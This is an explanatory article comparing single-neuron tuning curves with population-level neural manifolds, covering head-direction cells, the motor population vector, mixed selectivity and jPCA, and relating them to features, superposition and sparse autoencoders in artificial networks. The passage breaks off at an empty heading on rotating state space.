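# Single-neuron tuning, population manifolds and the nature of features in artificial neural networks

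## What are tuned neurons, neural manifolds and network features?

Single-neuron tuning is the relation between one neuron's activity and something else, such as the direction an animal is facing. A neural manifold is the shape that the joint activity of many neurons traces out. Neuroscientists use both to describe how brains represent the world, but they disagree about which is closer to how brains work. Researchers who study artificial neural networks call the things a network represents its features, and they now have a similar disagreement about whether a feature corresponds to a single direction in the space of the network's activity or to a curved surface in that space. Much of the vocabulary applies to both brains and artificial networks, and "unit" can mean a single neuron in either.

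### Tuning curves

Some neurons in the mammalian brain, called head-direction cells, each fire fastest when the animal's head faces one particular direction in the horizontal plane, the cell's preferred direction, wherever the animal stands and whatever it is doing. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, measured this while rats looked for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across, with a white card on the wall as the main landmark. Fine wires in the postsubiculum, a region connected with the hippocampus, picked up the electrical pulses (spikes) of single cells, while a camera tracked two coloured lights on the rat's head sixty times a second. For each small range of head angles, the researchers divided the number of spikes by the time the head had spent in that range. Plotting these rates against angle gives a tuning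 curve, which is a unit's average response as a function of a stimulus, movement or other variable.

Taube and colleagues recorded 239 cells, of which 61 were head-direction cells. They examined 24 of these closely and found peak rates between 5 and 115 spikes per second. A cell usually fired over a range of about 90° and was nearly silent outside it, and the cells' preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle. A triangle adequately fitted each cell's curve of firing rate against head direction. Later authors more often describe the curve as bell-shaped, as in *A minimalistic representation model for head direction system* (2024).

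If we arrange the cells in a circle on paper, in order of preferred direction, the active cells at any moment form a bump centred on the current heading, and the bump moves round the circle as the head turns. Mammalian cells need not lie in that order in the tissue, but they do in the fly. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes a fly compass circuit that is physically shaped like a ring, in which a peak of activity moves round as the fly turns.

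### State space and neural manifolds

The same activity can also be described across all the cells at once. In a simplified example, four cells prefer north, east, south and west. Each fires at 40 spikes per second when the head points in its preferred direction, and its rate falls linearly to zero at 90° on either side. (Real tuning curves are narrower, but wide ones keep the example to four cells.) Listing the four rates in order gives (40, 0, 0, 0) for north, (20, 20, 0, 0) for north-east and (0, 40, 0, 0) for east. Each list is a point in a space with four axes, one for each cell.

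State space is the general version of this. It has one axis per unit, and the activity of the whole population at one moment is a point in it. As the animal turns full circle, the point traces a closed loop. With more cells and rounder tuning curves, the loop's corners smooth out and it becomes a ring. Plotting the point's position along one axis against the direction the animal faces gives the tuning curve of one cell.

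Recordings support this. In the mouse study *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, researchers laid out the momentary states of a population of head-direction cells as a ring and used each state's position as a "virtual" head direction. Tuning curves computed from the virtual direction matched those computed from the real one.

The ring is a neural manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved surface in state space that the activity of a population of brain neurons stays on or close to. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay by a neuroscientist who favours the approach, sets three conditions: the activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth and continuous, and it has fewer dimensions than the population has neurons. The neuroscientist expects some colleagues to disagree with this definition.

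Mathematicians define a manifold more strictly, as a space that looks like ordinary flat space when one zooms in far enough on any point, as the surface of the Earth does. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that the structures neuroscientists find in real data often don't meet this definition. Neurons are noisy, so the same stimulus produces a slightly different point each time, and experimenters sample only some of the possible stimuli. The data therefore form a cloud of points, and researchers presume that a manifold underlies it. Neuroscientists also apply the word to flat subspaces, to trajectories and to the set of responses that one object evokes when seen from different angles.

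"Low-dimensional" can refer to a manifold's intrinsic dimension or its embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the manifold a point is. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. The surface of a bowl has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates give any position on it, and an embedding dimension of three, because no flat sheet contains it. The loop of the four idealised cells has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the heading alone fixes the point. Its embedding dimension is three. The four rates always add up to 40, which confines the loop to a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional state space, but the loop bends too much to fit in a plane.

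### Principal component analysis

Researchers often look for low-dimensional structure with principal component analysis (PCA). It first shifts the cloud of points in state space so that its average is at the origin. It then finds the direction in which the points have the greatest variance, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones, until there are as many components as axes. (In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.) The analyst keeps only the first few components. For the four-cell loop, with all headings equally common, the components hold 40, 40, 20 and 0 per cent of the variance. An analyst who kept only the first two would see a flat square and miss how the loop bends out of the plane.

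PCA therefore finds flat spaces. No principal component of the four-cell loop corresponds to heading, even though only heading varies. Chung and Abbott describe a similar case, in which a population responds to stimuli that differ in two variables. The responses lie on a two-dimensional surface, but the surface may be so convoluted that PCA returns a space of many more dimensions. Finding the surface requires a nonlinear method, and many of these methods assume a simple topology and can fail on more complex shapes.

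A flat projection can still be informative. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) took seven head-direction cells whose preferred directions covered the circle, ignored their known order, and searched for the order that best fitted the loop in the population activity. The selected order gave an angle that varied smoothly across the first two principal components and roughly matched the animal's tracked heading, apart from which direction around the circle counted as positive.

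### Features in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number. The numbers a layer produces for a given input form its activation vector, which is again a point in a state space, usually called activation space in this field. A language model processes text in short pieces, and each piece has an activation vector at every layer.

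A direction in activation space is a vector φ of length one. The dot product φᵀh measures how far an activation vector h extends along φ. Researchers can also add a multiple of φ to h and see how the network's output changes. The axis of a single unit is a direction, but most directions involve many units.

Definitions of "feature" vary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use it for any geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. Both definitions allow a feature to be a circle. Suppose a network represented a compass heading as a point on a circle. The point's two coordinates, the cosine and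 sine of the heading, would not be independent, since the value of one fixes the other up to its sign.

Taube's approach of studying single units is harder to apply to artificial networks because many of their units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that responds both to cats and to cars. Neuroscientists use a broader term, mixed selectivity, for a unit whose response depends on several variables at once, often on their combination. The hidden layers of a language model apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the units' axes a privileged basis, a set of axes that the system's physics or architecture singles out. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no such operation, so there is little reason to single out its units' axes. Barez and colleagues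 explain that rotating these axes would leave the relevant computation the same.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers all features, and its weak form covers some.

### Superposition

If features are directions, a space of d dimensions can hold at most d features at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. These features can interfere with one another only slightly in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

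Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of the mechanism. A small network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. If x holds five features and h has two dimensions, the features can be represented by five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart round a circle. When one feature is on at full strength, the readout Wᵀh is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. An offset of −0.31 cancels the neighbours, and ReLU removes the negative values. Only the correct feature remains, at a reduced strength that slightly longer arrows would restore. If two features that are two steps apart are on together, their arrows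 partly cancel, and the only feature that appears in the output is the one between them, which was off. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are on at the same time.

The claim that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, since they can also arise in networks with no more features than units.

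### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. It is itself a small neural network, which researchers train on activations from the network they want to study. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each number in z by its own direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximation Dz of the original vector. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. In the standard version, training minimises

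‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, and it pushes most of them to zero; the constant λ sets how hard. A direct count of the nonzero entries would be the more obvious penalty, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training could not use it. Researchers usually also fix each column of D at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the numbers in z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty and leave the code no sparser. Another version does without the penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

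A dictionary feature is one learned direction together with its activation, the corresponding entry of z. To label it, researchers collect the inputs on which that entry is largest and look for what those inputs share. Dictionary learning has a forerunner in neuroscience, where studies broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

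Each dictionary feature is by construction a straight direction in activation space, but a network may represent a variable along a curve. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations in an artificial network that represents the values of one variable. The imagined network that represents compass headings on a circle would have one. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might cover the circle with many dictionary features, each active on one stretch of it, much as head-direction cells with different preferred directions cover the range of headings. This kind of covering, by dictionary features or tuned units, is called tiling.

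### Realism and instrumentalism

Realism is the view that a described entity, such as a ring in the brain's state space, exists in the system. Instrumentalism is the view that it is only a useful way of describing the system, just as an average household size of 2.4 is useful although no household contains 2.4 people. A person can hold one view about single units and the other about manifolds. Barez and colleagues list a related question among the open problems of their field, which is whether researchers should accept all of several descriptions of a network that fit the same behaviour or expect one to be correct.

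Realists and instrumentalists agree that head-direction cells exist but disagree about what their tuning curves show. A realist takes the curve to show that the cell's function in the animal is to represent a direction. An instrumentalist takes it to summarise a correlation, measured in one cylinder with one cue card on the wall, that helps an experimenter predict spikes.

A direction in the residual stream is harder to single out, since it is one of infinitely many and no component of the network corresponds to it. Instrumentalists can argue that the tools that find directions are unstable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the dictionary features recur. Realists can answer that adding certain directions to an activation changes the network's output as one would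 expect from their labels, which would be odd if the directions were only a way of describing the network.

No separate part of the brain corresponds to the ring of head-direction activity, at least in mammals. A realist would point out that the ring does not depend on the animal looking around. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, it keeps its form during REM sleep, and activity that strays from it tends to return. An instrumentalist can accept both findings and reply that the cells and their connections produce this behavior, and that the ring is a compact description of the states they settle into.

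## Why did neuroscientists turn from single neurons to populations?

For decades, most neuroscientists who studied sensation or behavior in animals recorded from one neuron at a time and asked what made it fire. This approach worked well in vision, and researchers built a theory of perception on it. Neuroscientists began turning to populations mostly outside the visual system, where tuning curves proved broad, changeable or hard to interpret.

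### The case for single neurons

In 1959 Lettvin and colleagues reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow, who had worked on the same cells, recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that at first he didn't believe much of the claim. He later described the cells as performing "feature extraction", which engineers were then beginning to see as a necessary early step in recognising complex patterns.

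In papers of 1959 and 1962, Hubel and Wiesel described something similar in the brain itself, in single cells of the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Many of these cells hardly responded to diffuse light but fired strongly to a bar or an edge at one orientation. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that this tuning came from the cell's connections. Each cell that sends signals to the cortex responds to light in a small patch of the visual field. If a cortical cell receives input from several cells whose patches lie in a row, it will respond best to a line along that row. This suggested that later stages could combine lines into more complex shapes in the same way.

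Barlow turned findings like these into a general theory in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. It made five claims:

- To understand how the nervous system produces behaviour, one should study the interactions between individual cells, and not anything coarser or finer.
- Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as they can.
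- Development and experience match the pattern that triggers each sensory neuron to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
- A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
- A high firing rate in such a neuron means a high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

The doctrine implies that a researcher could, in principle, work out what each high-level neuron stands for by studying it alone. It does not require one cell for each object, since several of these neurons can be active together.

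The best-known evidence for such neurons came later, from people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from eight patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, to find where seizures began. One hippocampal unit responded to several different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else the patient saw. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. A face and a written name share no visual pattern, so researchers call these units concept cells.

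Concept cells fit Barlow's fourth claim, but they do not show that each concept has its own cell. A patient sees only a small selection of pictures, so a cell that responds to one of them may also respond to many things the patient was never shown. Many cells must also respond to Aniston, because if only one did, a few dozen electrodes would almost never find it among the vast number of cells in the region.

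### The population vector

Cells in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, are far less selective. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The surrounding buttons were 12.5 cm from the centre, spaced at roughly equal angles in three dimensions. The researchers recorded single cells and counted each cell's spikes from when the target lit up until the movement ended.

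Of 282 cells, 224 fitted a simple tuning curve:

d(**M**) = b + k cos θ

Here d(**M**) is the cell's firing rate for a movement in direction **M**, and θ is the angle between **M** and the cell's preferred direction **C**. The constants b and k differ from cell to cell. In the paper's example cell, b was 17.4 and k was 17.3 spikes per second, so the fitted rate was about 35 spikes per second in the preferred direction, 17 at right angles to it and almost zero in the opposite direction. No cell fired for only one or two neighbouring targets. A cosine changes slowly near its peak, so a single cell gives a poor estimate of direction, yet a monkey can aim its arm precisely.

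Georgopoulos's solution was to treat each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the difference between the cell's current rate and its constant b, and a negative difference reverses the arrow. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

**P**(**M**) = Σᵢ (dᵢ(**M**) − bᵢ) **C**ᵢ

The sum points in the direction of the movement if all N cells have the same k and their preferred directions are spread evenly over the sphere. For every cell whose arrow leans to one side of **M**, another cell's arrow leans equally to the other side, so the sideways parts cancel and the sum is (kN/3)**M**. An uneven spread of preferred directions would bias the result.

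In the recordings, the direction of movement generally fell within a 95 per cent confidence cone around the population vector. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) described the code again with 475 tuned cells in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*. Georgopoulos also calculated the vector every 20 milliseconds for reaches on a flat surface, and found that it predicted the direction of a reach before the arm moved. It also pointed towards the target while monkeys waited up to three seconds for a signal to start.

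This was hard to reconcile with Barlow's second claim, because most of the cells changed their activity with movements in any direction. But the formula still depends on single-cell tuning. It starts from each cell's preferred direction, and combining the population's many imprecise signals produces a precise one.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Later studies of motor cortex cast doubt on the preferred directions themselves. Many cells' firing rates rose and fell several times during one reach. A cell's preferred direction while the monkey prepared a reach barely predicted its preferred direction during the reach. Researchers also could not agree on which aspect of movement the cells represented.

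Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, compared two accounts of these responses. In the first, the rate of neuron n is a function of movement parameters such as hand velocity or target position:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

In the second, the population is a dynamical system, which means that its present state, together with any outside input u, determines how it changes:

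ṙ(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t)

Here r is the list of all the neurons' firing rates and ṙ is its rate of change. A pendulum is an example of such a system. We need both its position and its velocity to predict where it will go next, and a plot of one against the other shows the state moving round a loop. If motor cortex works this way, single neurons will "display 'tuning' only incidentally", because their activity reflects the internal workings of a system that generates movement.

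The researchers analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from four monkeys, plus 364 recordings made simultaneously with implanted electrode arrays. Each of nine datasets contained between 27 and 108 types of reach, and monkeys had time to prepare before a signal to go. The analysis used firing rates averaged over repeated trials. It first reduced each dataset to its six largest principal components, then fitted the equation ẋ = Mx to the reduced state x, with M restricted to skew-symmetric matrices. These are matrices in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and they produce pure rotation. In two dimensions the equation becomes

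ẋ₁ = −ωx₂, ẋ₂ = ωx₁

so that each coordinate drives the other, with opposite signs, and the state goes round a circle at speed ω. The method, called jPCA, finds the plane in which this tendency is strongest.

In that plane, the population state rotated for about one cycle, starting from its position at the end of preparation. It rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches went in opposite directions, and whether the hand's path was straight, clockwise or anticlockwise. The plane accounted for 28 per cent of the data's variance on average, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent.

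Churchland and colleagues then ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to the velocity and speed of the recorded reaches, and on recordings of the monkeys' muscles. They found no robust or consistent rotations in either. They also compared fast and slow reaches. The rotations had about the same speed in both cases (in one monkey, 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones) but a larger amplitude for fast reaches. Cells that represent movement would be expected to change their activity faster when the movement is faster. A simulated population driven by two rotations of fixed frequency could closely reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle. Its units also changed their preferred reaches between preparation and movement, as real neurons do.

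These results are good evidence that some of the complexity in single neurons comes from a simpler pattern in the population. They are weaker evidence against tuning in general, because velocity-tuned units with different delays also produce rotations. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) showed this in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, although they too favoured a dynamical system.

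Population geometry also offered an answer to the older question of how an animal can prepare a movement without making it when the same cells are active in both. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* credits this answer to Kaufman and colleagues in 2014. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates. If one cell speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the other slows down by 10, the population state changes but the sum stays the same, so the muscle's response does too. Kaufman and colleagues found that preparatory activity lay mostly along directions like this, and that activity moved into other, orthogonal directions when the movement began. Neither cell's tuning curve alone would reveal this arrangement, because it depends on how the two cells' rates combine to drive the muscle.

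### Mixed selectivity and the exclusive-or problem

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for flexible behaviour, have mixed selectivity. This frustrated researchers who wanted a label for each cell, but Rigotti, Fusi and others argued that mixed selectivity was useful.

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, followed by picture C or D. It should release a lever if it sees B then C or A then D, but not otherwise. One purely tuned unit has a rate r₁ of 1 after B and 0 after A. Another has a rate r₂ of 1 for D and 0 for C. The monkey should therefore release the lever when exactly one unit is active, which is the exclusive-or of r₁ and r₂.

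A linear readout multiplies each rate by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ. It must respond when only one unit is active, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ, and their sum must exceed 2θ. It must not respond when neither unit is active and the total is 0, so θ cannot be negative. The sum of the weights therefore also exceeds θ, and the readout wrongly responds when both units are active, whatever the weights. In state space the four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

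Adding a unit that fires only for B followed by D solves the problem. With its rate as r₃, the readout r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ and a threshold of 0.5 give the right answer each time:

| Pictures | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ (mixed) | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A, D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The mixed unit moves one corner of the square out of the plane, so another plane can now separate the pairs. The unit must combine the variables nonlinearly, because a rate of r₁ + r₂ would leave the four points in a plane and add nothing that the readout could not already compute. There are 16 ways to divide four cases into those that need a response and those that do not. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the two pure units, and all 16 once it has the mixed unit.

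Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, applied this reasoning to 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Four objects gave 12 ordered pairs, and the two kinds of test doubled these to 24 conditions, which can be divided into two groups in more than 16 million ways. To measure the dimension of the population's responses, the researchers estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout of the neurons could make. The dimension was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made errors. The researchers also removed each cell's average preference for one aspect of the task, and could still decode that aspect from the population. This is possible because a cell can fire more for one kind of test with some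 pairs of objects and less with others. These differences cancel out in the cell's average, but a readout that combines many cells can still use them.

The fall in dimension on error trials suggests, but does not prove, that monkeys use the mixed responses. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) point out in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* that a readout can also fail because the responses are noisier, and that some errors come from exploratory behaviour that increases noise.

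A single neuron could still compute exclusive-or if it did more than add its inputs and respond above a threshold, which is the only kind of readout the proof covers. For example, a neuron could give one input a weight of +1 and the other −1, and fire whenever the absolute value of the total exceeds 0.5. It would then fire only when exactly one input is active. Some real neurons may be able to do something similar. Gidon and colleagues (2020) found electrical spikes in the input branches of neurons in slices of human cortex that were largest for moderate input and shrank as the input grew stronger. Such a branch can respond to either of two inputs but not to both. The case for populations must therefore rest on flexibility. A brain with one specialised neuron for every possible division of 24 conditions would need millions of them, whereas a varied set of mixed neurons lets one simple readout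 learn whichever division a task requires.

### Context-dependent choice

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) brought mixed selectivity and dynamics together. Two monkeys watched a patch of moving red and green dots for three quarters of a second. In some trials they had to report whether most of the motion was to the left or the right, and in others whether red or green was more common. The shape and colour of the point they stared at indicated which question to answer, and they answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. The monkeys based their choices mostly on the relevant property.

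A standard explanation was that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues tested this with 388 single-unit recordings and 1,014 recordings that each combined a few neurons, from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. The activity of individual units reflected a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. To separate these variables, they reduced the population activity to 12 principal components, then used linear regression to find four orthogonal axes, one for each variable.

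In monkey A, the population activity still carried the irrelevant information. Strong motion (about 50 per cent of the dots moving coherently) pushed the population state further along the motion axis when motion was irrelevant than weaker motion (about 15 per cent) did when it was relevant. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the weaker motion had a large one. The axes also stayed much the same between contexts, which ruled out the idea that the brain selects an input by turning its axis towards the choice axis. Monkey F's responses to motion led to the same conclusions, but its responses to colour were too ambiguous to exclude early filtering.

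To find a mechanism that fitted the data, the researchers trained an artificial network of recurrently connected units on a similar task, without specifying how to solve it. The trained network had an approximate line attractor, a line of states where activity can come to rest, and its position along the line represented the evidence so far. Each input pushed the state off the line, and the state then relaxed back. How far it ended up moving along the line depended on the overlap between the input and a "selection vector", which changed with context. Relevant motion moved the state along the line, while the effect of an equal push from irrelevant motion faded, leaving the state near where it had started.

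The line and the selection vector exist only as patterns across many units, so this is the clearest case so far of an explanation that can't be stated one unit at a time. Whether monkeys use the same mechanism is less certain, since a network that matches the data shows only that the mechanism is possible. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) used a new method and again found both relevant and irrelevant information in prefrontal cortex. But it also found that each variable occupied several dimensions and that the early accumulation of evidence gave way to rotations, which is more complex than movement along one fixed axis.

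### The population doctrine

By 2019 some neuroscientists wanted to replace Barlow's doctrine with a new one. Ebitz and Hayden, who credit the idea to Saxena and Cunningham (2019), define the population doctrine as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They build it on five concepts. State spaces and manifolds describe which patterns of activity occur. Coding dimensions are directions in state space along which activity varies with some piece of information, such as Mante's motion axis. Subspaces are sets of dimensions with a particular role, such as preparing a movement. Dynamics are the forces that carry activity from one state to the next. In a review of dynamics, Vyas and colleagues (2020) describe a neural population as a system that computes through the way its activity changes over time.

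The population doctrine differs from the single-neuron approach in treating the recorded neurons as a partial view of the state of a larger system. It does not depend on recording many cells at once. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their units in separate sessions and combined them afterwards, while other researchers have recorded many neurons simultaneously and still analysed them one by one.

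As early as 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the basic unit was the cell assembly, a group of connected cells whose activity can reverberate among them in a way that studying each cell alone would not explain. *Barlow versus Hebb* (Eichenbaum, 2018) contrasted this view with Barlow's, in which a neuron detects a feature and the task is to find out which one. In Hebb's view, a neuron can belong to many assemblies, so its responses to unrelated things are to be expected. Eichenbaum argued for adopting the assembly as the unit of cognition.

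Critics have replied that population methods only repackage what single-neuron studies had already found. Ebitz and Hayden answer that a population description is worthwhile if it suggests a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. They cite work by Jaegle and colleagues on the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area where the direction of the population's state vector encodes which object an animal sees. The vector's length predicted how well the animal would later remember the object. That length is essentially the total activity of all the cells. Researchers studying single neurons could have calculated it, but they had little reason to add up the activity of cells with different preferences.

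They also report that cells without tuning can contribute to a coding dimension. Shared noise is enough to explain this. If a tuned cell's rate is a signal plus noise and an untuned cell's rate is the same noise alone, subtracting the untuned cell's rate from the tuned cell's recovers the signal. An experimenter who discarded untuned cells would lose the information needed to remove the noise.

Such examples justify studying populations, but calling the population *the* fundamental unit is a stronger claim. Ebitz and Hayden themselves hold that adopting a new level of analysis does not require discarding the others.

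### The case that single cells still matter

The strongest versions of the two doctrines predict different kinds of cell. Barlow's view of high-level neurons implies that many of them should have one clear meaning. If mixing is as useful as Rigotti and colleagues suggest, neurons should combine variables in many different proportions and not fall into separate types. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) describes the second case as a population without cell categories, where highly selective neurons lie at one end of a continuous range.

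Prefrontal recordings contain both kinds of cell. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) studied monkeys that compared two numbers and reported whether they were the same. Some neurons responded only to number or only to the decision, while others combined them. Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. The 2022 review describes purely linear mixing as marginal in recorded data, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. The disagreement matters for the exclusive-or argument because only nonlinear mixing expands what a readout can compute.

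In a much larger survey, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions of mice performing a visual decision task. They tested whether units with similar response profiles formed distinct clusters. Across the cortex as a whole they did, and the clustering followed the anatomical connections between regions. Within individual regions, clusters were rare and occurred only in primary sensory areas. Regions with less clustering had higher-dimensional responses, as advocates of mixed selectivity would expect.

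The survey suggests that Hubel and Wiesel studied the kind of area where sorting cells by what they respond to works best, and that Barlow had weaker grounds for extending the idea to high-level neurons. Concept cells are still a good reason not to dismiss his extension. A single hippocampal cell in a patient can respond to both a face and a name, and the survey of mouse cortex does not settle whether the idea holds in the human medial temporal lobe, where these cells occur. Even where cells do not form types, a neuron's contribution still depends on its position in the cortex and its connections, which a population average would hide.

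## Are tuning curves and manifolds two descriptions of the same activity?

The single-neuron and population doctrines disagree partly about what neuroscientists should measure and report, and the mathematics is fairly clear on this point. A population's tuning curves determine its manifold, but many different sets of tuning curves can produce a manifold of the same shape.

### From tuning curves to a manifold

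Suppose that n units respond to a variable x, such as a heading, and that unit i has the tuning curve fᵢ(x). If we ignore noise, the state of the population for a given x is the point

**f**(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x))

As x runs through all its values, this point traces out the manifold. In a table with one row for each unit and one column for each value of x, each row is a tuning curve and each column is a point on the manifold.

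If the tuning curves are continuous, similar values of x give nearby points, so one variable produces a curve and two variables usually produce a surface. If different values of x give the same point, the curve crosses or retraces itself. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, give an example in which the responses of two units trace a curve that crosses itself, and adding a third unit removes the crossing.

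The manifold depends on which units a researcher includes. If every unit responds the same way to opposite directions, population activity goes around its loop twice during one full turn of the stimulus. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* examined responses to stimuli that differed only in one angle. Groups of neurons chosen for their selectivity to orientation or direction gave different representations of the circle of angles.

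One can also derive tuning curves from the manifold, as *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* did for head-direction cells. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* recovered the ring-shaped manifold without the animals' headings, using only neural recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice.

*Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* obtained tuning curves from a fitted model of mouse thalamus. In the model, a few hidden variables z change over time, and a set of weights **c**ᵢ converts them into the firing rate of unit i. The tuning curve is then the weights multiplied by the average hidden state at each heading θ:

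fᵢ(θ) = **c**ᵢ(θ)ᵀ E[z | θ]

These curves matched the measured ones almost exactly. This is weaker evidence, because the model received the animal's heading as an input.

### Broad and narrow tuning on a ring

The shape of the tuning curves determines how strongly the manifold bends. Suppose first that the units have cosine tuning, with preferred directions θᵢ spaced evenly round the circle:

fᵢ(θ) = b + a cos(θ − θᵢ) = b + a cos θ cos θᵢ + a sin θ sin θᵢ

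Every unit's response is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, plus a constant. The population state is therefore a constant vector plus cos θ times a second fixed vector and sin θ times a third. With three or more units whose preferred angles are evenly spaced, the second and third vectors have equal length and are at right angles, so the manifold is a flat circle of radius a√(n/2). Its embedding dimension stays at 2 as more units are added.

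Now suppose that each tuning curve is a Gaussian bump of width s radians, wrapped round the circle. We can write the bump as a sum of waves with one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The amplitude of the wave with k cycles is proportional to exp(−k²s²/2), so its variance is proportional to the square of that, exp(−k²s²). Each wave needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, just as in the previous case. The variance is divided among the waves as follows:

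| Cycles per turn | Share of variance, s = 1 | Share of variance, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 28.4% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 18.1% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 6 or more | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

At s = 1, or about 57°, the first wave accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, so two dimensions are enough. At s = 0.3, or about 17°, reaching 95 per cent takes five waves, which span ten dimensions, although nine are just enough if components are counted singly. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in both cases. The narrower case is closer to the tuning that Taube and colleagues measured in rats. The same arithmetic applies to any set of bump-shaped responses that tile a circle, including the activations of dictionary features.

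Tuning width also changes which headings are far apart in state space. At s = 0.3, hardly any units respond to both of two headings 60° apart, so the distance between those headings in state space is 98 per cent of the distance between opposite headings. At s = 1 the figure is 54 per cent. Kriegeskorte and Wei call wide tuning a "lumper" code and narrow tuning a "splitter" code, because narrow tuning separates similar stimuli about as well as very different ones.

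### Rotating state space

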